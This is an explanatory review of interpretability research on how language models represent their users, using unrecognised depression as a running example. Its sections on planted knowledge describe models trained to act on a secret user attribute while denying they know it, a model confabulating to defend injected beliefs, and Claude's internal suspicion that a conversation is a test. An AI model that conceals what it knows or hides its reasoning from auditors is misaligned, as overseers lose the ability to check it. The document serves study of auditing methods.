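Each model also has a default user. In all three models, the average user vector decoded to a man who was European, middle-income, apolitical and emotionally neutral. OLMo represented 82% of users as emotionally neutral. For a woman who asks only about caffeine and screens, a reading of "neutral" may therefore mean that the model detected no evidence of her emotional state.

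### Probes trained on announcements

The same study tested whether probes trained on open statements can read beliefs that form in natural conversation. The researchers put a statement such as "I don't have much money" before an unrelated task and trained probes on the resulting activations. On new tasks with the same kind of statement, the probes for Llama had a macro-F1 of 0.99. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 score over all possible values, so rare values count as much as common ones.) On natural conversations, their score fell to 0.43, where chance is about 0.34. Probes for Qwen3 and OLMo showed a similar drop. Llama probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 on natural conversations and 0.72 on the open statements.

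This result makes it less likely that a probe trained on messages that say "I'm depressed" could detect unrecognised depression. But the comparison changed the definition of a correct answer as well as the type of message. For the artificial messages, the correct answer was what the user had said, while for the natural ones it was the model's answer in the multiple-choice test. A probe could therefore read an internal estimate correctly and be marked wrong because the model's stated answer was different. The probes also still had some ability to rank users, with an AUC of 0.66. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's probes did transfer from open statements to hints, although those hints were also artificial.

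### Asking the model about its own estimate

Belief Self-Distillation relies on models to state their beliefs accurately, which they may not do. A researcher tested this with users' ages in Llama-3.2-3B, using 600 artificial conversations written by Chen's team. Probes sorted the users into children, adolescents, adults and older adults with up to about 95% accuracy. When a child handed the computer to his mother, the probes' estimate changed almost at once, but when the new user took over without saying so, the change took up to two exchanges on average.

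The researcher then asked the model which age group the user belonged to, using conversations with only one user. It nearly always answered "child". In another version, the researcher assigned each age group a random six-character code in the prompt and told the model to include the code for the user's age group in its reply. Accuracy was again low, and highest for children.

Steering the activations towards the user's true age group made the reports more accurate in both versions, and steering them away made the codes less accurate. Because the codes were random, steering could not have worked just by making a word like "adult" more likely. But steering towards the true group also gives the model the answer, so the result shows that the model can use this direction in its reports but does not show that it had access to an accurate estimate beforehand. The probes are weak evidence of such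 an estimate, since word counts alone do just as well on Chen's conversations. A larger model might report much more accurately.

*Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026) overwrote models' internal representation of what the user had asked for. The models could not detect the change, and they defended the false version when challenged. The paper suggests that models in earlier work could notice an added concept because it stood out from the input, whereas overwriting leaves nothing to compare the false version with. The experiments did not test beliefs about users, but a model with an altered estimate of its user might also defend it without detecting the change.

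### Estimates that both methods could miss

Both methods need someone to choose the attributes or questions. Holmov's list includes "sad", a passing mood, but omits depression. Choi's decoder can take a question about any attribute, but someone must think to ask it. Natural language autoencoders describe activations without such a list, and Transformer Circuits Thread reports that they can reveal a user's gender.

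A harder problem is that both methods could miss an estimate that shows in neither the model's behaviour nor its stated beliefs. Choi's decoder learns from beliefs that show in behaviour, while Belief Self-Distillation learns from beliefs that the model states when asked. Suppose a chatbot's developers have trained it not to comment on mental health. The woman who wakes at four asks for a better evening routine, and it gives her the same advice as everyone else. When asked about her emotional state, it picks "neutral". Its activations might nevertheless contain a strong estimate that she is depressed. Choi's filter would discard this conversation because the answers don't reveal the belief. Holmov's training would treat "neutral" as correct and train the user vector to reproduce it.

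Choi's decoder might still detect such an estimate, since it learned to read attributes that were missing from its training. But if it answered "depressed", the researchers couldn't tell whether it was right, because they can check its answers only against the model's behaviour. Simple probes could miss the estimate. In a network that counts objects in images, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found activations that changed the network's answer when researchers swapped them, even though probes could recover little about the count from them.

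A readout can also accurately report a model's belief about a user when that belief is false. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 1,000 users are depressed, and the model represents 200 users as depressed, of whom 60 are. A perfect readout reports all 200, and editing the representation changes the model's advice as expected. But 140 of those 200 users are not depressed, and the readout omits the 40 depressed users the model missed. Both tests compare the readout only with the model, so researchers would need clinical interviews with the users to discover either kind of error.

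## Searching for concepts nobody has named in advance

Probes and decoders can find only what somebody has thought to look for. But a network that learns to predict people's words may come to track things about them that no researcher has considered, such as whether a user has stopped confiding in friends, or a way of phrasing things that tends to precede depression and has no name in psychiatry. To find these, researchers have to look for patterns in the activations first and then work out what they mean.

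### Sparse autoencoders

The most common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large learned dictionary. *Mood Matters* (2026), a paper on how sensitivity to syntax weakens chatbots' safety training, sets out the two steps. The first turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and the second turns that list back into an approximate activation x̂:

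f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Training sets the weights W and the constants b. The function σ leaves most of the strengths at zero, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀,

where ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second charges a price λ for every feature in use.

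Suppose that activations have two entries and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the imaginary direction for low mood. The activation (1.2, 1.6) is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, and also 2 times the third. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty is λ for using the mood direction alone and 2λ for using the other two together. If activations often lie along the mood direction, training will tend to find it, even though nobody specified mood in advance.

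Real dictionaries are much larger. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) used up to 131,072 features for Llama-3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. Not all of these features mean something to a person. *Mood Matters* notes that this depends on how sparse the features are and how well they reconstruct the activations.

### How features get their names

A new feature is only a numbered direction. To name it, researchers collect the texts in which it is most active and look for what those texts have in common, or have a language model look. If the top texts are all complaints about lying awake, researchers call the feature "insomnia".

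A feature's name can fail to describe what activates it. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blogger's guide to the field, gives the example of a feature that researchers took to mean "God". The feature might actually activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or even on text with no logical connection to God.

One reason is that the top texts are a small and unusual sample. If a feature is active on 50,000 tokens and a researcher reads the top 20, the name is based on 0.04% of the cases. An "insomnia" feature might also be active at half strength on any mention of a time of night. The woman who wakes at four in the morning would then activate it whether she was depressed or had an early flight. Researchers can reduce this risk by sampling texts from the whole range of activation strengths and checking whether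 the name lets them predict which new texts will activate the feature.

A dictionary can also lack a feature for something the model does represent. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams that mapped the same model reported different results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the gaps as unpredictable and suggests that sparse autoencoders may miss concepts that are rare or that emerge only from connecting many pieces of evidence. One reason they may miss rare concepts is that training rewards lower average reconstruction error, and a feature that improves the reconstruction of one token in a thousand reduces that average a thousand times as much as one that gives the same help with one token in a million. An estimate of unrecognised depression would be rare and would depend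 on combining faint signs.

Even a good dictionary produces more feature activations than anyone can read. If 50 features are active at each token, a 300-token message produces 15,000 activations, many of them about syntax or particular words. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes a preliminary remedy in which the model's activations are averaged over a whole message and the autoencoder is trained on the averages. The same message then has only 50 active features.

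They tried this on a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. In one conversation, the assistant said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it was 95 (it is 88). The most active ordinary features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the most active message-level feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles. A language model acting as judge preferred the message-level features as a description of a message 77% of the time. But when it had to use the features to pick the right message out of ten, it succeeded only 74% of the time with message-level features, compared with 95% with ordinary features, which preserve more detail. Mood probably belongs to a whole message more than to any one word, so averaging might help to find it, but averaging would also dilute a single revealing phrase, such as "what's the point" in an otherwise practical request.

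### Features for emotions

Researchers have found emotion features in such dictionaries. Those in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* predicted how people perceive emotion in several languages, and strengthening them changed the emotional tone of the model's writing. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* (2026) examined a task closer to user modelling, in which a model infers an emotion. An average of 251 features per model, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for a substantial part of the effect on the model's answer. The autoencoder had learned these features without labels, but the researchers picked them out by their effect on emotions that already had names, so they would have missed a feature for an unnamed state.

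Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues also began with named concepts in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026). They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, without using the word for the emotion. They averaged the activations for each emotion and subtracted the average across all emotions, which gave one direction per emotion. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral conversations.

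In one of their tests, a user says they feel great because a dose of the painkiller Tylenol has taken away all their pain, and asks for help getting more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a life-threatening amount whose danger the user overlooks, the "terrified" direction became more active in the later layers while the model was still processing the user's message. Only the number had changed, so the model must have combined it with what it had learned about the drug.

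This user has failed to recognise a danger, though, not a feeling. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the reading as the model's assessment of the situation. If we treated every reading on a user's words as the user's own emotion, we would wrongly conclude that this cheerful person was terrified.

### Whose emotion it is

A direction can also refer to different people at different points in a conversation. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages in which the user's feelings should differ from those in a suitable reply. Readings at the end of the user's message hardly correlated with readings just before the reply (0.11). The readings just before the reply predicted its emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than those from the user's message did (0.59). So a "sad" reading usually concerns the user during the user's message and the character the model is playing during the reply.

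The model represents the user's emotion along other directions while it writes its reply. The researchers varied both speakers' emotions independently in artificial dialogues, and found one set of directions for whoever is speaking and another, nearly at right angles to it, for the other person. They found the same pattern when they replaced the user and the assistant with "Person 1" and "Person 2", so they found no direction reserved for the user. When Claude responded to a plain greeting, strengthening the "nervous" direction for the present speaker made Claude sound nervous, while strengthening the one for the other speaker made Claude say "Don't worry, I'm here to help."

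In one test conversation, a user wrote nonsensically in technical jargon, and Claude considered in its written reasoning whether the person was confused or had symptoms affecting their perception. The "afraid" direction was active during that reasoning. Sofroniew and colleagues take it to represent the assistant character's concern, not the user's fear. But its activity still depends on how the user wrote, so a search for features that predict vulnerability could find this direction and mislabel it as the user's fear.

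The researchers also looked for a lasting record of what a character feels, including feelings the character hides. They trained a classifier to identify a character's emotion from the model's activations during that character's lines, using dialogues whose introductions described the emotion. Among 15 emotions, it chose the right one 76% of the time when the character hid the emotion and 39% of the time when the conversation was about a neutral topic, compared with 7% for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. The introductions also stated what the characters felt, so the model did not need to infer it.

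A related experiment produced directions that respond to denial. The anger direction was active on phrases like "I am not angry" in contexts where the speaker might well be angry. When the researchers strengthened the fear direction, a character who had received a death threat replied that he wasn't afraid of anything. Such a direction could be active both when someone sincerely denies being depressed and when someone conceals it, so it would not separate unrecognised states from undisclosed ones. The directions were also active on some strongly positive messages, and the researchers could not explain why.

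### Single neurons

Researchers turned to learned dictionaries because individual neurons seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated concepts. Several results from 2026 suggest that neurons are more useful than they seemed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in his post *I Can See Everything*, called this an important advance but warned against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. In November, Anthropic's researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron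 rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

Neurons have an advantage over dictionary features in a search for unnamed concepts, because they are part of the model itself, while a dictionary can omit features. But somebody still has to name them. In November 2026, Neuronpedia, a public site for exploring models' internals, announced on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that it had added 8.6 million neurons from nine models, an average of nearly a million per model. Even understanding each neuron separately would not show whether the model combines several signs into an estimate of depression.

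### Descriptions in ordinary language

Natural language autoencoders replace the dictionary with sentences. To build one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic start with two extra copies of the model they are studying. One copy, the describer, receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the rebuilder, which keeps only the model's earlier layers, receives those paragraphs and nothing else, and tries to reproduce the activation. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt version, the aim is to minimise the average of

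‖h − R(z)‖².

Reinforcement learning trains the describer to write descriptions that help the rebuilder reconstruct the original activation, while the rebuilder learns to reconstruct it more accurately. Nobody needs to know what the activation means. If users' occupations affect activations, for example, a description that mentions the occupation should allow a better reconstruction than one that omits it.

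The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − R(z)‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always producing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The finished autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation was still missing. A faint estimate of someone's mood could easily be in the missing part, since leaving it out would hardly affect the score.

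The objective doesn't require readable English either. The describer and rebuilder could develop a private code, and in some early experiments the descriptions did turn into garbled text. The researchers therefore began by training both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of a text. This training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Paraphrasing the finished versions' descriptions or translating them into French reduced the scores only slightly, so the researchers found little sign of a code. But *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, points out that the descriptions sound like an inner monologue partly because Opus 4.5 wrote the first examples that way. Sounding like a private thought therefore doesn't make a description of a user more trustworthy.

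Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions by checking whether they included information that the activations should contain, such as a user's gender or occupation when the context implied it. Results on these and other tests improved over training in three Claude models. The researchers acknowledge that a language model with access to the full text would probably do well on all of the tests. The tests therefore show that descriptions can recover such traits from activations, but not that they reveal anything a careful reader of the conversation would miss.

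### An English message and a Russian reply

The method's most relevant result came from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in other languages. In one case, it replied in Russian to a distressed user who had written in English at three in the morning, with a glass of vodka and their mother asleep in the next room.

The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was Russian. The mention of vodka probably didn't cause the Russian reply, because the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

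The researchers then examined five conversations in which Claude had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. The descriptions mentioned the language of the coming reply well before Claude used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated foreign users' messages into English for the training data but left the replies in the original language, which would have taught the model to work out each user's "real" language and answer in it. They searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

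In those examples, the inference would have been correct, because the English text did come from a message in another language. The model could reduce its training error by detecting slight traces of the original, and it applied the same cues to people who had written in English themselves. Nobody had programmed it to infer users' native languages or thought to train a probe for this. But the researchers knew where to look only because the replies were so strange. If a model had inferred that the same user was depressed and replied slightly more gently, nobody would have had a reason to investigate.

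### Invented details

Some claims in the descriptions are false. When Claude processed a couplet about a man and a carrot, the describer quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes in the descriptions were more often right than names, quotations and other specifics, and that false claims were usually at least related to the text. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers then deleted one claim at a time to see how much worse the rebuilder did. Deleting true claims made it do worse on average than deleting false ones, but the results were too noisy to show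 whether any particular claim was true. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, adds that the researchers try to confirm findings by independent methods before fully trusting them, as they did by finding the faulty training data.

These rules are less helpful for mental states. The researchers could identify false claims about a text by reading it, but they can't learn that way whether the model represents the writer as depressed. "The user is depressed" is also a broad theme, so the first rule would favour it even when it was wrong. Repetition may not help much either. If the describer tends to associate trouble sleeping with depression, it may mention depression at every token where sleep comes up. Like Choi's decoder, the describer is a language model and could make the inference itself, although it has less information because it receives only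 one activation at a time.

A stronger check is to change what the model has reason to believe and see whether the descriptions change too. Anthropic's researchers did this for Claude's suspicion that a conversation is a test, which also can't be observed directly. According to Anthropic, descriptions showed this suspicion on 26% of problems in a well-known coding benchmark and in less than 1% of real conversations. They showed it more often when the researchers steered Claude towards the suspicion, and usually less often when the researchers rewrote test questions to be more realistic. The two versions of the sleep request, with and without the neighbour's dog, would allow a similar check for depression.

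The way researchers combine descriptions also affects the rate of false positives. In the study of suspicion, they sampled 50 tokens per conversation and counted the conversation as positive if any of the 50 descriptions showed suspicion. Suppose a describer wrongly mentioned depression in 1% of its descriptions, independently each time. Under the same rule, about 39% of users who weren't depressed would count as positive (1 − 0.99^50).

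### Asking instead of describing

Activation oracles are a supervised alternative that, like Choi's decoder, answer questions about an activation. This is convenient for testing a hypothesis, but the question gives the oracle a hint. If researchers ask whether a model represents the user as a Russian speaker, the oracle can produce a plausible answer without relying on the activation. It is better evidence if a describer mentions Russian without being prompted.

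The oracles that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained were sensitive to wording, and rephrasing a question raised or lowered their scores by about 10%. They also confidently made up answers. The researchers suspect that their simple training method made both problems worse.

However, each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 5 million. A practical approach would be to describe a small sample of activations to find candidate concepts, then test the promising ones on many users with a method that needs less compute, such as a probe.

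### A search for an unrecognised state

None of these studies searched for a mental state that users had not recognised. Suppose researchers recruit 1,000 people who say in private that they aren't depressed, and record a model's activations on their messages. Six months later, clinicians find that 100 of them are depressed. The researchers then compare the average activation of each of 131,072 features between the early messages of those 100 people and those of the other 900. Since everyone denied being depressed, a feature that only reflected that denial could not distinguish the groups.

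But many features will distinguish them by luck. Suppose the researchers keep every feature with a difference so large that it would arise by chance only 1% of the time, and that 20 features carry a real signal, each with an 80% chance of passing. About 16 of those 20 pass, along with 1% of the other 131,052, which is about 1,311. Only about one in 80 of the features on the list carries a real signal. A researcher reading the list would find some with convincing names, such as "loneliness" or "sleepless nights", even if those had passed by chance.

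Testing the surviving features on new people removes most of the accidents. If the researchers repeat the test with two further groups of 1,000, the expected numbers are:

| Stage | Real features left | False features left |
|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 131,052 |
| After the first group | 16 | 1,311 |
| After the second group | 13 | 13 |
| After the third group | 10 | 0.1 |

This requires 3,000 participants and misses half of the real features. The alternative is to use only the first group with a much stricter threshold. To keep the chance of even one false feature at about 5%, the researchers could divide 5% by the number of features. Each feature would then have to show a difference that arises by chance only once in 2.6 million tests. With 100 depressed people and 900 others, that would require an AUC of about 0.65 from a single feature. The Facebook study reached 0.69 with all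 its words and topics together, so this threshold would exclude most real but faint signals. Searching several layers, or trying several ways of averaging a feature over a person's messages, adds more tests and makes the problem worse.

Testing a feature on new participants doesn't rule out every error. As in the Facebook study, writing about hospitals might predict depression, so a feature that tracks mentions of hospitals could pass the test in every group without being an estimate of depression. The researchers would need to check whether the feature still predicted the outcome among people with similar health, and whether it improved on predictions from simple word counts.

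They should interview the people in the later groups at the start as well as after six months. Otherwise, the surviving features might reflect only a risk of depression. The first group doesn't need these interviews, because its purpose is to produce candidates.

The researchers then interpret each surviving feature by reading texts across its whole range and proposing a name. They write new messages that vary the named property while keeping the topic and length the same. A natural language autoencoder might suggest a second name for comparison. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave feature directions to the describer for Gemma-3-27B, one of two open models with describers on Neuronpedia. It sometimes produced a reasonable name that matched the texts in which the feature was most active. Lin and Chanin call the experiment "super unscientific" and don't know why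 it works. Even so, if the two methods give different names, the researchers know to keep looking.

The last step is steering, in which the researchers strengthen the feature while the model answers ordinary messages and compare the change in its advice with the change caused by random directions. They could also steer with text, by changing "the user is depressed" to "the user is well" in a description, having the rebuilder turn both versions into activations, and adding the difference to the original activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this technique on a couplet that Claude was about to end with "rabbit". They replaced every reference to the rabbit rhyme in the description with a mouse equivalent, and Claude changed the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Even if steering changes the model's advice, the evidence that the feature is related to depression still comes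 from the interviews.

### Patterns that match no word

A feature may pass every test on new people and still make no sense to anyone who reads the texts that activate it most strongly. It may combine several unrelated things, one of which happens to predict depression, or it may track something simple that the researchers overlooked, such as message length. It may also track a real pattern that people have no concept for, such as a particular way requests get narrower over several weeks.

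Researchers can investigate such a feature without naming it. They can rewrite messages one property at a time and record what changes the feature's activation. They can also show people examples with high and low activation and test whether they learn to sort new ones. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles improved on some concepts without having a word for them. If people can learn to sort the messages, they can at least perceive the pattern, and someone may eventually describe it.

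Natural language autoencoders are poorly suited to these cases because they can only report what can be put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that some information in activations may be "unverbalizable", meaning that the model can't express it in language. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 Anthropic paper on Transformer Circuits Thread, reports that Claude has a small set of representations it can describe and reason with, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. If an estimate of a user's mood belongs to the automatic part, the describer may leave it out. However, the describer learns to read activations directly, so it may be able to describe things that Claude itself can't.

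An unnamed feature would also be hard to use responsibly. Suppose it gave the woman with the sleep problem a high score, and high scores had predicted depression in three groups. A clinician could tell her that people with similar scores are more often depressed, but not what in her messages had produced the score. If an ordinary habit of hers had wrongly raised it, she would have no way to point that out.

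## Experiments with knowledge planted on purpose

When a decoder or a describer indicates that a model represents its user as depressed, researchers usually can't check the result, because the representation formed on its own and they have no other record of it. One way around this is to train a model to act on a chosen fact while denying that it knows the fact, and then test which methods recover it. Because the researchers planted the fact, they can check each method's answer against it. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study.

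### A chatbot that treats every user as a woman

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained Google's Gemma 2 9B to treat every user as a woman. They used 500 questions that people might ask about themselves, with answers that suited a woman. In one, the user asks how much iron someone "with my characteristics" needs each day, and the answer is 18 milligrams, the recommendation for most women aged 19 to 50. They trained a second version to treat every user as a man, with 8 milligrams as the answer to the same question. The users never stated their gender, so each version had to infer it from the answers.

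Another 150 examples taught the model to decline when users asked it to state their gender. The model then often confused questions about the user's gender with questions about its own, so the researchers added 75 examples in which it replies that an AI has no gender. They also mixed in ten times as much ordinary conversation on unrelated topics.

To check that the model had learned the fact, they gave it 400 new questions with two possible answers, such as which pair of sex chromosomes the user has. The original Gemma scored at or near chance. Without being told the user's gender, the trained versions did about as well as the original did when the question began by stating it.

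This check tests behaviour. *Did you lie?* (2026), a study of lie detectors, argues that it is hard to show that models trained this way represent the secret rather than having only learned which answers to give. The new questions make plain memorisation unlikely, but the model may have learned a general habit of giving advice aimed at women, as writers for a women's magazine do without judging whether a particular reader is a woman.

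### The logit lens

One of the methods that Cywiński and colleagues tried is the logit lens, which reads a model's intermediate activations as word predictions. It takes the conversion into probabilities that normally follows the last layer and applies it early, to the activation h_ℓ at some middle layer ℓ:

p = softmax(W · norm(h_ℓ)).

Here norm rescales the activation, W holds one list of weights for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Suppose we skip the rescaling, activations have two entries, and the vocabulary contains only two tokens: "tired", with weights (1, 0.5), and "fine", with weights (0.5, −1). An activation of (2, 1) gives "tired" a score of 2.5 and "fine" a score of 0, which softmax converts to 92% and 8%.

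This can work because every layer adds to the same running total, so a word made likely by earlier layers may be visible in the middle layers even if later ones suppress it. When the version trained on men answered a question about posture, its reply contained nothing about gender, but "masculinity" was sixth on the logit lens's list of likely tokens. The list was also noisy, with "Women" in 38th place. The method can show only what fits into a single token, so it might pick up "sad" but not "has stopped confiding in friends".

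### What a weaker auditor could recover

The auditor was a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. The researchers wanted it to be weaker than the model it examined, because the people and programs that check the most advanced models will probably be weaker than those models too. The researchers told the auditor that the other model had been trained to know the user's gender, showed it one question and reply, and had it guess "male" or "female". The questions were on topics where gender rarely matters, such as eye strain or what to eat before a run. In some runs the auditor also received the output of an internal method, applied either to the trained model or, as a control, to the original Gemma.

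| Information given to the auditor | Correct, using the trained model | Correct, using the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Question and reply only | 51.8% | – |
| Plus logit lens tokens | 68.2% | 51.5% |
| Plus tokens most similar to the activation | 55.7% | 49.3% |
| Plus descriptions of sparse autoencoder features | 85.4% | 50.0% |
| Plus tokens most similar to those features | 57.6% | 42.4% |

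Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the replies alone were almost useless to this auditor, while the feature descriptions let it identify the planted gender most of the time. The control matters as much as the 85.4% because, if the questions themselves had hinted at a man or a woman, the original model's activations would have reflected the hint too, and the auditor would have beaten chance in the right-hand column.

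The best result also depended on knowing what to look for. The auditor had up to 200 features to consider for each question, and first discarded every description unrelated to gender. A researcher with no particular state in mind could not filter this way. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) repeated the test in *Retrieval is Enough* and found that the sparse autoencoder fell to chance without the filter.

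Methods that used only the model's text, and not its activations, did better than all of these, at over 90%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for internal methods. *Pando* (2026), which proposes a different test, points out that when questioning can draw hidden information out of a model, it is hard to tell what the internal tools contribute.

### When the trace is too easy to find, or absent

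Including unrelated conversations in the gender models' training helps with a known problem. Planted knowledge can make internal methods look better than they are, because training a model on a single narrow subject can leave a mark on its activations even when it is processing something else, and an internal method can find that mark easily. When a model learns to estimate something about users naturally, it does so alongside millions of other things, and this may not leave such an obvious mark.

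Diluting the training data doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk displayed it about equally often. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder for activation oracles to identify in two of eight comparisons, easier in two, and made little difference in the other four. How a model acquired its quirk mattered much more. The oracles were right 41% of the time on average for models trained directly, but only 16% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's replies. A method's score on one planted model therefore doesn't reliably predict its score on another.

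Careless training can also make planted knowledge harder to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 models from the same project and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). A failure to find a planted fact may therefore result from damage that training did to the model.

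The other problem is that the fact may not be active when researchers look for it. Cywiński and colleagues also trained models to play a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word such as "gold" without saying it. Logit lens tokens raised the auditor's success rate from 42% to 84% when the models were giving hints, but only from 1% to 4% when they were refusing to name the word. The researchers suggest that a model can refuse without using the secret word, so its activations at that moment often contain no trace of it.

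The gender models didn't have this problem. With feature descriptions, the auditor was right 87% of the time, even on direct questions about the user's gender. The difference may come from where the researchers took the activations. For the gender models, they used words like "I" and "my" in the user's message, which the network processes before it begins a reply, while for the guessing game they used the point where the reply begins.

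This affects how to examine a chatbot that gives advice on sleep. If its developers have trained it to decline all questions about diagnosis, its activations may contain little about depression while it declines to answer "Am I depressed?" and more while it works out what to say about waking at four in the morning.

### From a planted gender to a natural mood

Newer tools read the gender models more accurately. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) introduced an activation oracle in *Activation Oracles* that beat all the earlier internal methods on these models. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's retest, the oracle was right 91% of the time. Their own method, in which an AI agent writes pairs of contrasting sentences and computes a gender direction from them, was right 94% of the time. But gender is an unusually easy target because it has a name and a simple direction, and the oracle's training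 data already included examples of classifying gender.

A more basic difference from a natural user model is that the planted fact was the same for every user. The model trained on women's answers assumed its user was a woman before processing the message, so it never had to infer anything about the person. A constant fact is also easier to recover, because an auditor can combine readings from different conversations. If each reading is right 68% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 conversations is right about 97% of the time. Natural estimates can't be combined across users this way, because 25 people's messages don't show whether a 26th person is depressed.

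Karvonen and colleagues also ran a test in which the facts varied. They trained models on invented biographies of 100 people, each with a favourite food, a country of origin and four other attributes. They then gave the oracle only the activations for "My name is" followed by one of the names. It named the right attribute about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models answered correctly more than 80% of the time, so they had learned the facts, but the oracle missed most of them. Even in this test, the models had been taught each fact and didn't have to infer anything from how the person wrote.

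Users also know their own gender, so the design has no equivalent of a person who is wrong about herself. Only the chatbot concealed information, and that information was at most an undisclosed fact about the user.

Szablewski and colleagues got their strongest results by comparing a model with planted knowledge to the original model it was made from. This comparison is not possible for a chatbot that became sensitive to mood during ordinary training, because there is no otherwise identical model without that sensitivity. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which measures how much internal tools help an auditor, describes it as unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

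These experiments do give a reason to distrust commercial chatbots' denials. Gemma learned to say that it couldn't determine a user's gender while giving advice that depended on it, and researchers could detect this from its activations. If one of the commercial chatbots says it has formed no view of a user's mood, that is weak evidence that it hasn't.

### A closer experiment

A test that resembled unrecognised depression more closely would need hidden states that differ between users and show up only in indirect cues. Researchers would have to simulate the users to fix the true answer in advance, and the simulated users should neither know nor say that they have the condition.

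Several projects from 2026 have built parts of this, for other purposes:

- *MemAudit* (2026) gives each simulated user a hidden profile with 31 dimensions, fixed in advance and kept out of the opening request. It uses them to audit what an AI agent's long-term memory has picked up.
- In *Mind2Dialogue* (2026), one changing mental state determines what a simulated user says and also guides an assistant that has direct access to it. A second assistant then learns from the first one's replies without being given the state, so it has a reason to infer the state from the conversation.
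- *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) had Claude play users based on health survey profiles who disclose only some of their background to a chatbot that can't see the profile. These users know that something is wrong, since their instructions say they haven't been feeling like themselves.
- *SimAI* (2026) comes nearest on awareness. Some of its simulated patients' states carry the label "initially subconscious", and the patient doesn't recognise them until something in the conversation brings them out.

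A weakness of the approach in *SimAI* for this purpose is that the model playing the patient has the hidden state in its instructions, so it may give stronger hints than a person who hadn't noticed that state. It would be safer to give the simulator only details, but not the diagnosis that connects them. For example, the character wakes at four, has stopped phoning her sister and left a birthday dinner early. Other characters would wake at four for other reasons, such as a baby or a neighbour's dog.

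The details should come from real people. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared patients simulated by 17 models with real respondents who had the same total scores on psychiatric questionnaires. The simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real respondents. On most questionnaires, they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level, while real people answered "not at all" much more often. Such patients would be an easy test for a detector because each one shows a little of every symptom, whereas a real person might have terrible sleep and no loss of appetite.

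Researchers could then train a chatbot, as in *Mind2Dialogue*, on replies that suit each user's hidden state, while also training it to deny having any view of the user's mental health. After confirming on new users that its advice depends on the hidden state, they would try the internal methods, telling some auditors to look for depression and telling others nothing. They would need to plant the ability in several different ways, because the results of Szablewski and colleagues depended so much on training.

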